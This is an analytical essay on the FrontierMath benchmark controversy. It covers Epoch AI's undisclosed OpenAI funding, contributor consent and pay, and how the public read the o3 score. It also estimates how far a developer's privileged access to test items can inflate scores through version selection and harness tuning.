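The argument justifies the deal with OpenAI only if the gain in public knowledge outweighs any harm from helping OpenAI. People will weigh these differently because they disagree about whether faster AI progress is harmful. Epoch AI is officially neutral on that question and its staff are split, so it need not count some help to OpenAI as a harm. Several objectors thought faster progress was dangerous. One commenter shared some of their concerns but still sided with Epoch AI. He cared less about how soon very powerful AI arrives than about how abruptly, and he didn't see FrontierMath making much difference to the abruptness. Another replied that the date mattered too, and that the information gained was probably not worth making powerful AI arrive sooner.

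How much the access helped OpenAI is easier to test with evidence than how much that help matters morally. Anthropic led Epoch AI's rankings in June 2026 without the access OpenAI had, so that access did not give OpenAI a lasting lead on this test. OpenAI could still have gained a few months when hard benchmarks were scarcer.

The benefit has limits as well. Sevilla acknowledges in Epoch AI's account that OpenAI's exclusive access "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". This is awkward for an argument from public knowledge, because those results first made the benchmark famous. Glazer wrote that keeping the problems secret also made the models' improvement harder for the public to understand. He wasn't sure the secrecy was worth the roundabout work of explaining the results, which included publishing problem authors' comments on the models' reasoning and holding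 a competition to measure human performance. Some secrecy would have been necessary whoever paid, but the reader who replied to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suspected that the exclusive deal also stopped Epoch AI from publishing problems once every leading model could solve them, which would have let people see what the scores meant.

### What the defenders concede

Epoch AI's leaders accept that they should have been more open with the mathematicians. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," Besiroglu wrote, adding that openness with them should have been a non-negotiable part of the agreement with OpenAI. Sevilla was more specific about what went wrong. According to Epoch AI, the organisation had told only the contributors who explicitly asked about OpenAI's funding. It now plans to tell every contributor about funding without being asked,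 and to name the funders of every benchmark when it is released.

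## The view that the fault was secrecy towards contributors and the public

Some critics accept that a developer may pay for a benchmark and even hold the answers, but object that OpenAI and Epoch AI hid their arrangement, a point the defenders concede. One LessWrong commenter objected to the concealment but not to the money or OpenAI's access to the solutions, and thought the o3 score was probably genuine.

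The secrecy may have wronged people in three ways. Some contributors might have refused to help OpenAI, but they had no chance to. Contributors may also have worked for less than they would have charged OpenAI. And readers took the o3 score for a result on an independent test that no developer had seen. The evidence for these harms is uneven, and weakest on pay.

### Consent

*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post written soon after the affair became public, suggests that some of the mathematicians might not have contributed if they had known about the funding and the exclusive access. People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI may be glad to help measure what models can do but not want to help OpenAI build better ones. The post compares contributing to the benchmark to making a shield and indirectly helping someone make a better sword.

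Contributors complain that Epoch AI left out a fact they would have weighed before agreeing to contribute. They can't say that it broke a promise about safety because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, Epoch AI had not presented FrontierMath as a safety project.

Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, reported on Twitter in January 2025 that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to the benchmark had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part had they known. The six were a small share of the contributors, who numbered more than 60 by the usual count and about 100 by meemi's, so it is hard to infer much about the rest.

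Lionel Levine, another contributor, thought it was clear from the beginning, "reading between the lines", that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. He judged that the work made a worse trade-off between safety and AI capabilities than his other research, and he drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it. He later thought he had been right to stay, because he learned a lot from working on something with direct impact.

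Levine's account shows that the sponsor's identity could nearly change a contributor's mind, and that a contributor who suspected the truth could still decide to go ahead. A defender could also cite it to argue that nobody was deceived, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because guessing that a company is paying is not the same as knowing that it will own the problems and hold the answers. Levine also does research on AI safety, so he was better placed than most mathematicians to guess.

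People disagree about whether Epoch AI kept quiet on purpose. One commenter suspected it did, because some mathematicians would have declined to work for an AI company and more would have declined to work for OpenAI. meemi agreed that some would have declined but offered a more charitable explanation, that perhaps the staff who recruited mathematicians had not sat in the meetings with OpenAI or had not thought about how contributors would feel. This is plausible for a small organisation and would make Epoch AI careless rather than manipulative, but the contributors would have been just as uninformed.

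The contract does not excuse Epoch AI's conduct in the weeks after 20 December 2024. It had permission to name OpenAI but, according to the original complaint, still told the contributors nothing directly. In January Epoch AI said it was contacting them individually to address their questions and concerns. OpenAI owned the problems by then, and Epoch AI did not offer in that statement to let contributors withdraw any of them.

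### Confidentiality in one direction

The omission looks worse because Epoch AI required contributors to keep the problems strictly secret to prevent leaks, while it was supplying their work to an AI company.

The duties ran this way because they followed the sale of the problems:

- The contributors sold their problems to Epoch AI and promised not to reveal them.
- Epoch AI delivered the problems to OpenAI and owed it secrecy in turn.
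- OpenAI, as the owner, was free to show the problems to its own researchers. Its only known promise about their use was the verbal no-training agreement.

No one involved had promised the contributors anything about where their work would go. The company with a model to train had only made a promise, while the strictest rules applied to mathematicians who had no model.

Some asymmetry is unavoidable, because the people who write a secret test must keep quiet about it and somebody has to receive the questions. But only the secrecy about the problems protected the measurement; hiding OpenAI's name did not help. Epoch AI could have named OpenAI while keeping the problems secret, as it did for Tier 4 in 2025. Aravind Asok (2025), in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, reports that the mathematicians at the Tier 4 symposium signed a non-disclosure agreement that covered only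 the problems they were delivering.

### Pay

meemi's argument about pay, which meemi considered relatively minor, is that many people will work for less at a non-profit funded mostly by philanthropy than on a project commissioned by OpenAI. Suppose a mathematician writes a problem for $500 but would have charged a technology company $1,500. The mathematician has in effect donated $1,000 to what looked like a charitable project. If the company in fact commissioned the project, it receives some or all of that donation in the form of cheaper problems.

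*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* puts the payments at around $300 to $1,000 per problem. At that rate, 300 problems would cost $90,000 to $300,000. Even if every contributor would have asked OpenAI for double, together they would have lost at most $300,000, and someone who wrote a single problem would have lost at most $1,000. Most of them probably cared less about the money than about whom they were helping.

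It is also unclear who gained from any discount. If OpenAI paid a fixed price, cheap problems would have left Epoch AI with more money for its other work, and the mathematicians' donation would have reached the non-profit after all. When one LessWrong commenter asked how much OpenAI had paid, an outsider replied with a rough estimate that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make, a range too wide to settle the matter.

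No contributor quoted in the dispute claims to have accepted a lower fee because of Epoch AI's status. Asok's account of recruitment for Tier 4 suggests that fees don't sway many mathematicians much. He says that when Epoch AI first offered money for problems of a certain type, many of the people it approached either doubted the offer was credible or weren't interested in the money. This weakens the claim that contributors lost income they cared about, but it arguably strengthens the complaint about consent, because people who don't work mainly for the fee have more reason to care what the work is for.

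### What readers thought the score meant

Individual readers had less at stake, but there were far more of them. Two days after the launch, Jason Rute, an AI researcher, asked on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean what Epoch AI was and why it had built the benchmark. In the thread (Rute and Eric, 2024), another member passed on replies that the benchmark's creators had posted on Twitter. One of them stressed that the dataset was "not publicly shared" apart from some examples. This was true, but readers could easily take it to mean that no developer had the dataset. The technology site Ars Technica reported that month that the questions were kept unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

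OpenAI announced its 25% score six weeks later, when this impression was well established. A reader who knew that OpenAI had commissioned the test, owned it, held most of the answers and graded its own attempt could have treated the score with caution. Most readers could not have known this until January. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes a Reddit user who complained that the benchmark "was sold to the public" as a way to evaluate leading models, with the support of renowned mathematicians.

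Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of those mathematicians, agreed. He had told the journal Science that if AI could get anywhere on the dataset, it was "game over for mathematicians". In *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), another thread on the Lean forum, he wrote that he had been "tricked" into saying this and that the affair had turned out to be a publicity stunt. He said he wasn't looking for an apology and found it "kind of funny".

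"Publicity stunt" seems too strong, because Epoch AI later published a much lower score for the released o3. But Buzzard had endorsed the test without knowing who had paid for it, and endorsements like his made OpenAI's announcement more impressive.

Rute thought Buzzard had a fair grievance about a separate matter, the difficulty of the problems. About a quarter were at the level of mathematical olympiads or undergraduate courses, while the best-known quotations from mathematicians concerned the hardest quarter. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that OpenAI had not broken its score down by difficulty, so o3 could in principle have reached 25% on the easy problems alone, but Glazer wrote on Twitter that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers. He added that of the problems he had seen models solve, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3.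 Still, a reader who saw only the headline could easily have imagined a model solving research problems that stump leading mathematicians.

Sarma and colleagues discuss FrontierMath alongside a 2025 case in which Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena that differed substantially from the model it released. In both cases, the reported number can be accurate while readers are wrong about what produced it.

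Rute nevertheless thought that people were being "way too hard" on Epoch AI. He argued that for years they had loosely trusted OpenAI and Google when the companies said they tried not to train on public benchmarks, whose answers anyone can download. He saw no reason for them to suddenly distrust OpenAI over this one. He expected the results to more or less hold up, and acknowledged that as an AI researcher he had conflicts of interest himself.

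This is a reasonable reply to people who accused OpenAI of cheating, but it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. When a benchmark is public, readers know every developer has the answers and can allow for it. With FrontierMath, they thought no developer had the answers. They might well have decided to trust OpenAI if they had known it had them.

### If Epoch AI had declared everything in November 2024

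People who object only to the secrecy would have no objection if Epoch AI had told every contributor in advance that OpenAI was paying, would own the problems and would hold most of the solutions, and had printed the same facts in its launch paper. Mathematicians who disliked the terms could then have declined or asked for more money, and readers could have judged the o3 score with those facts in mind.

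Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding and access for Tier 4, and several dozen mathematicians still took part, for a $1,500 stipend and their expenses. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), one participant recalls the work and mentions OpenAI's funding in passing. So openness did not stop Epoch AI from building the benchmark, and it probably wouldn't have in 2024 either.

The comparison is imperfect, though. Asok says that the participants had selected themselves for their interest in AI and that the vast majority came from California. He adds that many mathematicians have justified concerns about lending legitimacy to corporate projects. Those who felt this most strongly presumably stayed away, as consent should allow, so we can't infer from the turnout how many of the original contributors would have refused. If openness put some people off, it also made recruitment harder. Scientific American reports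 that only a small group of people in the world could write Tier 4 questions, so an evaluator can't easily replace those who decline.

Other critics think disclosure would have left much of the problem in place. Several LessWrong commenters cared most about OpenAI's ability to run the test whenever it liked, which they feared would speed up the development of dangerous systems. Even a mathematician who knew this and agreed to take part couldn't consent for everyone else who might be harmed. Romer describes OpenAI as paying secretly in return for privileged access, and a public announcement would have removed only the secrecy. Full disclosure also wouldn't have brought FrontierMath up to the standard preferred by Joseph Myers, another participant in Ericson and Rute's thread. He favored tests that use each problem once, run the models without internet access and never give the problems to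 the people building the AI.

Disclosure would have almost completely resolved the complaints about consent and pay, since both depend on what the contributors knew when they agreed. It would have helped readers less, because someone who learns that OpenAI held the answers knows to be careful with its 25%, but not whether the right figure is 25% or 15%. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* therefore asked for both the names of funders and of those with access, and a written agreement on whether a developer may use the data for training, validation or only evaluation.

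Epoch AI has changed its practices as well as its disclosures. On its page for Open Problems, it says that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work and that Epoch AI alone owns the collection. It also discloses that OpenAI is so far the only buyer of access to the programs that check solutions.

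## The view that privileged access is unfair even when disclosed

Other critics think disclosure would have fixed little, because OpenAI would still have had the benchmark problems and its rivals would not. One LessWrong commenter at first saw nothing very serious in the affair, but changed their mind because OpenAI could use the benchmark for "hillclimbing" (an informal name for score-guided development) and other developers couldn't. The commenter still thought the hidden funding was relatively minor.

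Some people who hold this view say OpenAI's access is unfair to its rivals, some say it misleads the public about how good the company's models are, and some say it speeds up the development of dangerous AI.

### Why a short-lived lie might pay

In January 2025, two days after Epoch AI published the terms of the agreement, Romer wrote an essay responding to Glazer's remark that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. Romer thinks this reasoning makes sense in science, where researchers caught lying about a result used to lose their careers. People shunned known liars to protect their own reputations, and the easiest way to look honest was usually to be honest. Glazer trained as a mathematician at Harvard, and Romer thinks Glazer applied these assumptions to an industry where they don't hold.

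The argument about technology companies runs as follows:

1. In some technology markets the winner takes all, and one company ends up with nearly all the customers.
2. A lie about a product can help a company pull ahead in such a contest.
3. The lie only has to last until the lead is unbeatable.
4. When the truth comes out, customers who would like to leave have nowhere else to go.
5. So the fear of exposure does not keep the company honest.

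A hypothetical example shows how this differs from Glazer's view. Suppose a lie brings a company $100 million, and exposure would cost it $500 million in lost business. Lying is then profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. But if the lie wins the company the whole market, exposure might cost it only $20 million, and lying would be profitable even if exposure were certain.

Romer's larger worry is that when people have no choice but to deal with dishonest firms, they stop shunning dishonest people too. He sees this happening even in universities.

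The argument is sound for a winner-take-all market, but AI has not been one so far. Anthropic led on FrontierMath eighteen months after the o3 announcement, and a customer who distrusted OpenAI could buy from Anthropic or Google. This doesn't fully answer Romer, because companies act on what they expect. If OpenAI's leaders believed in 2024 that one company would win the whole market, they had the incentive he describes, even if they were wrong. An inflated score could also attract investment, which a company may well keep after the inflation is discovered.

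Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a public test of graduate-level science questions, with its own runs of models released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the scores agreed closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. This counts against the idea that AI companies routinely make up numbers. However, anyone can rerun a public test, so a false GPQA score might be exposed too quickly to be useful. Rerunning the same questions also can't show whether a model trained on the answers.

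An incentive to lie doesn't show that anyone lied, and Romer gives no direct evidence that the o3 score was false. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. Epoch AI did publish its own score for the released model that April, but it didn't use the unseen problems Glazer had planned to use.

### A holdout set that the developer can read

Romer's criticism of the holdout set doesn't depend on whether OpenAI lied. Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the statements of 50 problems but withhold the solutions. Romer points out that a test problem is useless unless somebody can solve it. If Epoch AI can find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI can pay others to solve them too, or pay the original authors for their solutions. He concludes that the two organisations were creating "the illusion that there is a hold-out data set".

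OpenAI could easily have afforded to hire specialists to solve the 50 problems. According to Epoch AI, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Even if each of the 50 took three days at $1,000 a day, the total would be $150,000, well below the $400,000 that a LessWrong commenter estimated OpenAI had spent on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles. Finding the right specialists would have been harder, since the problems cover most branches of modern mathematics. By 2026 OpenAI could probably have obtained many of the answers without specialists, by running its best models repeatedly on each problem and taking the most common answer.

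Romer is right that withholding only the solutions can't stop a developer determined to cheat, but it still offers some protection against carelessness. If OpenAI has the answers on file, an employee can mix them into the training data by accident. Without them, somebody has to commission the answers, pay for them and find mathematicians willing to write them, and any of these people might later talk. The original authors would presumably also have to break their non-disclosure agreements to sell their solutions again.

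His objection does not apply to the Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI withholds completely, because OpenAI can't hire anyone to solve them without having seen them.

Romer's other complaint is that OpenAI's access is unfair to its rivals. He compares the company to a rich pupil called Sam, evidently named after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sam gets advance copies of every problem that could be on a mathematics exam and arranges plenty of help with the answers, while the other pupils first see the problems on the day. Romer thinks it absurd to defend this by saying that a few of Sam's problems came without solutions. Disclosure does little to address this complaint, because the exam would still be unfair if the other pupils knew about the arrangement.

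The comparison fits the contract quite well. Under the terms Epoch AI published, Epoch can test a rival's model but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the rival the problems. The comparison fits less well if OpenAI never used its advance copy to prepare, which McAleese said was the case for o1 and o3. OpenAI's access would then not have affected its score, but its rivals could not check this and would still be competing on a test that OpenAI owned.

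### A hard test as a target for developers

Some of the strongest objections on LessWrong came from people who worry that AI is advancing too fast to be safe. They would object even if OpenAI's score were accurate and every rival had the same access.

The argument starts from how developers improve models. Researchers try many changes and keep those that work, so they need a test on which better versions score higher. Once older tests are saturated, a new, harder test lets them measure improvement again.

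How often a developer can run the test also matters. If Epoch AI kept FrontierMath to itself and ran it only on new releases, OpenAI would get a few scores a year, which one commenter thought would be fine. But a developer with its own copy can test small experimental models and half-trained versions of large ones, and use each result to decide what to try next. Another commenter thought most of the gain in AI capabilities came from this kind of testing.

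One objector thought that some contributors who wanted to make AI safer had probably expected to help build "bright line warning signs", tests that would show when AI was becoming dangerously capable. If OpenAI used their problems to improve its models, their work would instead help bring those capabilities about sooner.

A promise not to train on the problems does not address this, because the developer can still choose training methods by how well they score. A user named bruce on an effective altruism forum asked how confident Epoch AI was that OpenAI would keep its promise in a broad sense as well as a "technically true" one.

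The effect may have been modest at first. Leading models solved under 2% of the problems when FrontierMath launched, and small experimental models would presumably have solved almost none. Developers can't use a test to tell which version of a model is better if every version scores about zero. FrontierMath would have become more useful to OpenAI as its models improved.

The main reply on LessWrong was that OpenAI could have made a similar test without Epoch AI, by using its own training problems or hiring mathematicians. The commenter asked how much more time that would realistically have taken.

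Building a benchmark like FrontierMath probably takes months. A LessWrong user who estimated its cost said that Epoch AI had advertised for a project lead on a contract of about seven months. The user put the cost at $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. For the 300 problems that OpenAI commissioned, the same method gives roughly $200,000 to $1.1 million. Either amount is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

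A critic in the thread on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* largely conceded the point about time, provided the mathematicians would have been equally willing to work for OpenAI directly, which some might not have been. The critic also doubted that a test made from OpenAI's own training problems would work as well, and another commenter argued that very hard, high-quality tests are much scarcer than training data.

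On balance, the reply seems to show that Epoch AI saved OpenAI some months at most on this tool. People who think the world urgently needs more time to prepare may consider even a small acceleration harmful, while those who think faster AI would be good will consider it a benefit.

The reply also leaves unclear why OpenAI paid Epoch AI at all, and OpenAI has not explained its reasons in any detail. It may have wanted an outside organisation to give the test a credibility that its own staff could not, since a record score on a private OpenAI exam would have impressed far fewer people. If so, misleading the public may be a larger problem than the speed that other critics worry about.

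### How the three harms come apart

Gary Marcus separately made two of these complaints to Fortune. According to Meyer, Marcus wanted OpenAI to reveal how much of "a competitive advantage" the arrangement had given it, and whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. He also asked about data augmentation, which means producing new training examples from existing ones. His complaint about the public was that OpenAI had staged its o3 presentation to look closer than it was to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

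Neither of these objections is about the speed of AI progress. One LessWrong commenter asked why people who feared rapid progress would care if OpenAI had faked o3's abilities, since that would slow AI down. The reply was that misleading people is dishonest, whatever its effect on the pace of development. That is a good reason to object, but it is separate from a concern about speed. A convincing fake might also lead rivals to spend more on catching up, so the effect on speed isn't obvious.

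Privileged access can mislead the public less when it speeds up AI development more. Suppose OpenAI used FrontierMath to choose between training methods and its score rose by 10 points. If the model became that much better at mathematics, the public learned something true and AI advanced faster. If the score rose without the model improving, the public was misled and AI did not advance. OpenAI gained an advantage over its rivals in both cases.

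Because the harms are separate, the remedies need comparing against each of them:

| Remedy | Unfairness to rivals | Misleading the public | Faster development |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator discloses who paid and who has access | Remains | Falls, though readers still can't correct the score | Remains |
| The developer promises not to train on the items | Falls if the developer keeps the promise | Falls if the developer keeps the promise | Remains if it can still run the test |
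| Every developer gets the same access | Mostly ends | Falls, though every score may now be inflated | Probably grows |
| No developer gets the items, and the evaluator tests only finished models | Mostly ends | Falls a good deal | Falls, though developers still have a score to aim at |

These critics disagree most about equal access as a remedy. In June 2025, Epoch AI promised AI companies equitable access to its future benchmarks. That addresses Romer's complaint about Sam, at least for rivals that can afford any fee. But critics who think hard tests help developers build dangerous systems would see equal access as worse, because more developers could use the tests.

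For example, any company can buy the solution-checking programs for Open Problems on the same terms. Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem whenever a program accepts a solution, which makes it harder for a company to hide what its models can do. But a buyer can presumably run the program on as many attempts as it likes. And although the terms were the same for every company, OpenAI was the only buyer Epoch AI had so far disclosed.

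In a June 2025 statement, Epoch AI acknowledged that many of its projects may advance AI, and said it would continue such work as long as the main purpose was public understanding. One co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Besiroglu and three colleagues left to start Mechanize, which makes data for automating people's jobs.

One LessWrong commenter asked Epoch AI to go much further and commit to three rules: full transparency about money from companies, no access to benchmarks for any company, and no non-disclosure agreements about such arrangements. The ban on access would help rivals and people worried about the speed of AI development the most, while the other two rules would mainly help the public.

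A developer can still pay for an evaluation under rules like these. Epoch AI tested Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025, and xAI paid for the work and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI says that it signed no non-disclosure agreement and would have published the result whatever it was. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, although technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems and may have lowered the score. The payment created a conflict of interest, but it did not give xAI a copy of the test.

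## What a developer can gain from seeing items without training on them

A developer that keeps a promise not to train on a benchmark's items can still gain from having them. It can score many versions of a model and keep the best, or adjust the software around the model until the score rises. It can use the solutions to check the programs that grade its models' work, and the questions to decide what training data to buy. It can also look at a result before deciding whether to publish it. Nobody outside OpenAI has measured any of this on FrontierMath, so most of the evidence comes from other benchmarks.

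### Inflation and earlier improvement

Part of the score a developer gains from having a test may be inflation that disappears on fresh problems. The rest is real improvement, which the developer reached sooner because it had the test.

In an intermediate case, a developer might train on thousands of problems written to resemble the test. The model would then also score higher on fresh problems of that kind, so the gain isn't inflation. But it could fairly be called "narrow improvement", since the model may be no better at any other mathematics.

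### Picking the best of many versions

The simplest method is to run every version of a model on the test and announce the top score. If k versions all have the same true success rate p, and each takes a test of n items, the best score will exceed p on average by roughly

√(p(1−p)/n) × E(k)

The square root is the standard error of one score. E(k) is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and it grows slowly, from 0.56 for two draws to 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

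Before the 2026 revision, OpenAI had solutions to 237 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath. If a model's true rate is 25%, the standard error on 237 problems is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 237), or 2.8 points. The best of twenty equally able versions would therefore score around 30%, about 5 points above its true rate. The table gives the same calculation for the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI held and for the 50,000 pictures in the validation set of ImageNet, an older image-recognition benchmark.

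| Versions tried | 28 items | 237 items | 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 points | 1.6 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 9.5 points | 3.3 points | 0.2 points |
| 20 | 15.3 points | 5.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 20.5 points | 7.1 points | 0.5 points |

This puts a rough limit on how much luck could have helped OpenAI in December 2024, when it reported that o3 scored 25.2% on 180 problems. If OpenAI had picked the best of twenty equally able versions of o3, the true success rate would have been about 20%, still ten times the previous record. If OpenAI looked at the scores only after choosing its version, as McAleese said, this kind of luck added nothing to the result.

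The formula also assumes that the versions succeed and fail independently, but versions of one model tend to miss the same items. A test that happens to suit one version will suit the others too, so their scores rise and fall together and the best score exceeds the rest by less. If the results of any two versions have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1−ρ).

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the 5.3-point excess for twenty versions to about 3.3 points. Versions of one company's model are probably more alike than 66 classifiers from many designers. If they agreed on 95% of the items,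 the excess would be about 2 points.

The same similarity makes a test more useful for real improvement. Suppose one training method produces a model that solves 30% of such problems and another produces one that solves 25%. If their results were independent, the better model would score higher on a 237-item test about 89% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, this rises to about 97%, because both models tend to fail the same hard problems and much of the luck cancels out. A developer that compares similar versions on its own copy of a test therefore gets fairly little score inflation and a good deal of guidance about which version is better. This supports critics who worry about faster development more than it supports those who worry about misleading scores.

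Scores can be inflated more when the developer uses each result to design the next version. Mania and colleagues explain that when k versions are chosen in advance and tested on n items, the error grows at most in line with √(log k / n), while a simple strategy that uses earlier scores can produce a bias of up to √(k/n). Going from 20 versions to 80 raises the first by about a fifth and doubles the second. The second is a worst case that real developers may never approach.

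*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the bias in automated searches, where a program proposes changes, scores them and builds on the winners. After 19 rounds, the reported improvement exceeded the improvement on 300 unused items by an average of 1.8 to 10.8 points, depending on how many items were used to choose the winners. Those sets had only 16 to 128 items, so the bias would probably be smaller on a test the size of FrontierMath.

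Luck also raises the top scores on public leaderboards, even when no developer does anything unusual. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software-repair tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

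Xu and colleagues could not confidently tell 13 of the SWE-bench models apart. If those 13 had been equally able and independent, the formula would give about 3 points of inflation, more than three times their estimate. Real models make some of the same mistakes and differ somewhat in ability, and both reduce the effect of luck.

### Re-tests of older benchmarks

Researchers can also look for inflated scores by writing a new test in the same way as an old one and running the same models on both. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for two sets of pictures, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Nearly everyone expected them to find inflation, since thousands of researchers had been choosing methods by their scores on the original pictures for almost a decade.

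Scores fell on the new pictures. But Mania and colleagues recount that the models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, even though there had been more time to adapt the newer models to the old pictures. Mania and colleagues put the effect of reuse at "limited to non-existent". *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) gives the usual explanation for the fall, which is that the new pictures differed slightly from the old ones.

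The ImageNet evidence is reassuring about selection, but less so for FrontierMath. With 50,000 pictures, luck can add only a fraction of a point to a score, while a test of 237 problems has a standard error about fifteen times as large. Also, no ImageNet entrant had a private copy of the test that its rivals lacked.

Re-tests of language models have been more worrying. GSM8K is a public set of school-level math word problems, and in 2024 researchers wrote a new counterpart called GSM1k. Scores on the two sets were correlated, but *Toward a theory of Evaluability* counts the comparison as evidence that a model's score on the old problems does not accurately measure how well it handles new ones. A leaderboard can rank models in nearly the right order even when their scores are too high.

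*VeRA* (2026) made a similar comparison on more recent models, using software to turn existing problems into fresh variants and running 16 models on both versions. Scores fell sharply on problems from the AIME, a well-known American school competition, but barely changed on the other sets. The AIME drop was 13.2 points larger than the drop on a comparison set of hard problems that had gone through the same process, and the pattern held for all 16 models.

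AIME problems and their solutions are widely available online, so ordinary contamination probably explains much of that gap. Neither GSM1k nor *VeRA* can isolate what a developer gains by using a test to choose between model versions without training on it. The ImageNet study comes closer, and it found little inflation.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that a whole field can overfit to a test when researchers choose methods by benchmark score, even if no one acts in bad faith. Researchers keep the techniques that score well on a popular benchmark and drop others, so over the years the surviving techniques become specialised for it.

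### Fitting the prompt and the software to the test

A developer can raise a score without changing the model by rewording the instructions, adding tools, allowing more attempts or correcting the format of the model's answers. On FrontierMath, a model must submit a short program that returns the answer. If it solves 65 of 237 problems but submits six of those answers in a format that the grader rejects, it scores 25% instead of 27%. A developer that can read the failed attempts will soon notice the problem, whereas a rival that receives only a score may never find it.

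Some of this fitting inflates scores. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic methods to search for better prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. When they picked the best prompt and reported its score on the same questions, the score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, depending on subject and search method.

Not all of that excess was luck. It was measured against the average performance of a weighted mixture of the shortlisted prompts, and the best prompt may really be better than the mixture. When the researchers picked the prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the average excess fell to between −0.4 and 1.7 points. Luck probably accounted for at most about 2 points of the original excess. That mattered because many of the real differences were tiny. Taking the top score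 correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 109 of 176 comparisons.

Adjusting the software that runs a model can affect its score far more than adjusting the wording of its prompts. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%.

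OpenAI's staff looked at some of the model's attempts and found two problems with the standard software. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also discarded the oldest part of the record once a game ran long. OpenAI changed both settings, so the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

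ARC Prize defended its standard setup, telling The Decoder that official scores use no settings specific to one company, so that comparisons are fair. It later began reporting results from both kinds of setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games outside the public set, for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
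|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

In November 2026, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted setup in ARC Prize's *Results*. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

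The gap of almost 30 points shows how much adjusting the setup can raise a score. The same model produced both scores, so neither a better model nor earlier sight of the games can explain the gap. OpenAI had found the faulty settings from games that anyone can play, and the improvement carried over to games outside the public set, so the higher score isn't inflated. OpenAI also says that it uses the two settings in its own products. If so, the higher score may be the better guide to what customers get.

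The higher scores do make comparisons harder. On the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, about 55 points above GPT-5.6's 7.8% two months earlier. ARC Prize's results list GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, a difference of 92 points, but much of the extra gain came from the change of software. The adapted setup also hides progress between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 because both score close to 100% on it, while GPT-6.2 scores almost 8 points higher on the standard setup.

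Privileged access gives a developer more failures to learn from. Every company can practise on ARC Prize's 25 public games. But OpenAI could test its software on hundreds of FrontierMath problems, while its rivals had about a dozen published samples. It could have learned a great deal about tools and answer formats this way, whether or not it did.

### Checking a grading model against expert solutions

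A developer can also use expert solutions to check a reward model, a program that scores another model's work. Developers use these scores to train models or to choose among several attempts at a problem. Some reward models score each step of an argument as well as the final answer, and these are hard to check on advanced mathematics because few people can tell whether the steps are right.

One critic of the FrontierMath deal suggested on LessWrong that its solutions would be very good material for this. The critic didn't claim that OpenAI had used them this way, and no public evidence shows that it did. If McAleese's denial is accurate, OpenAI didn't do so for o1 or o3.

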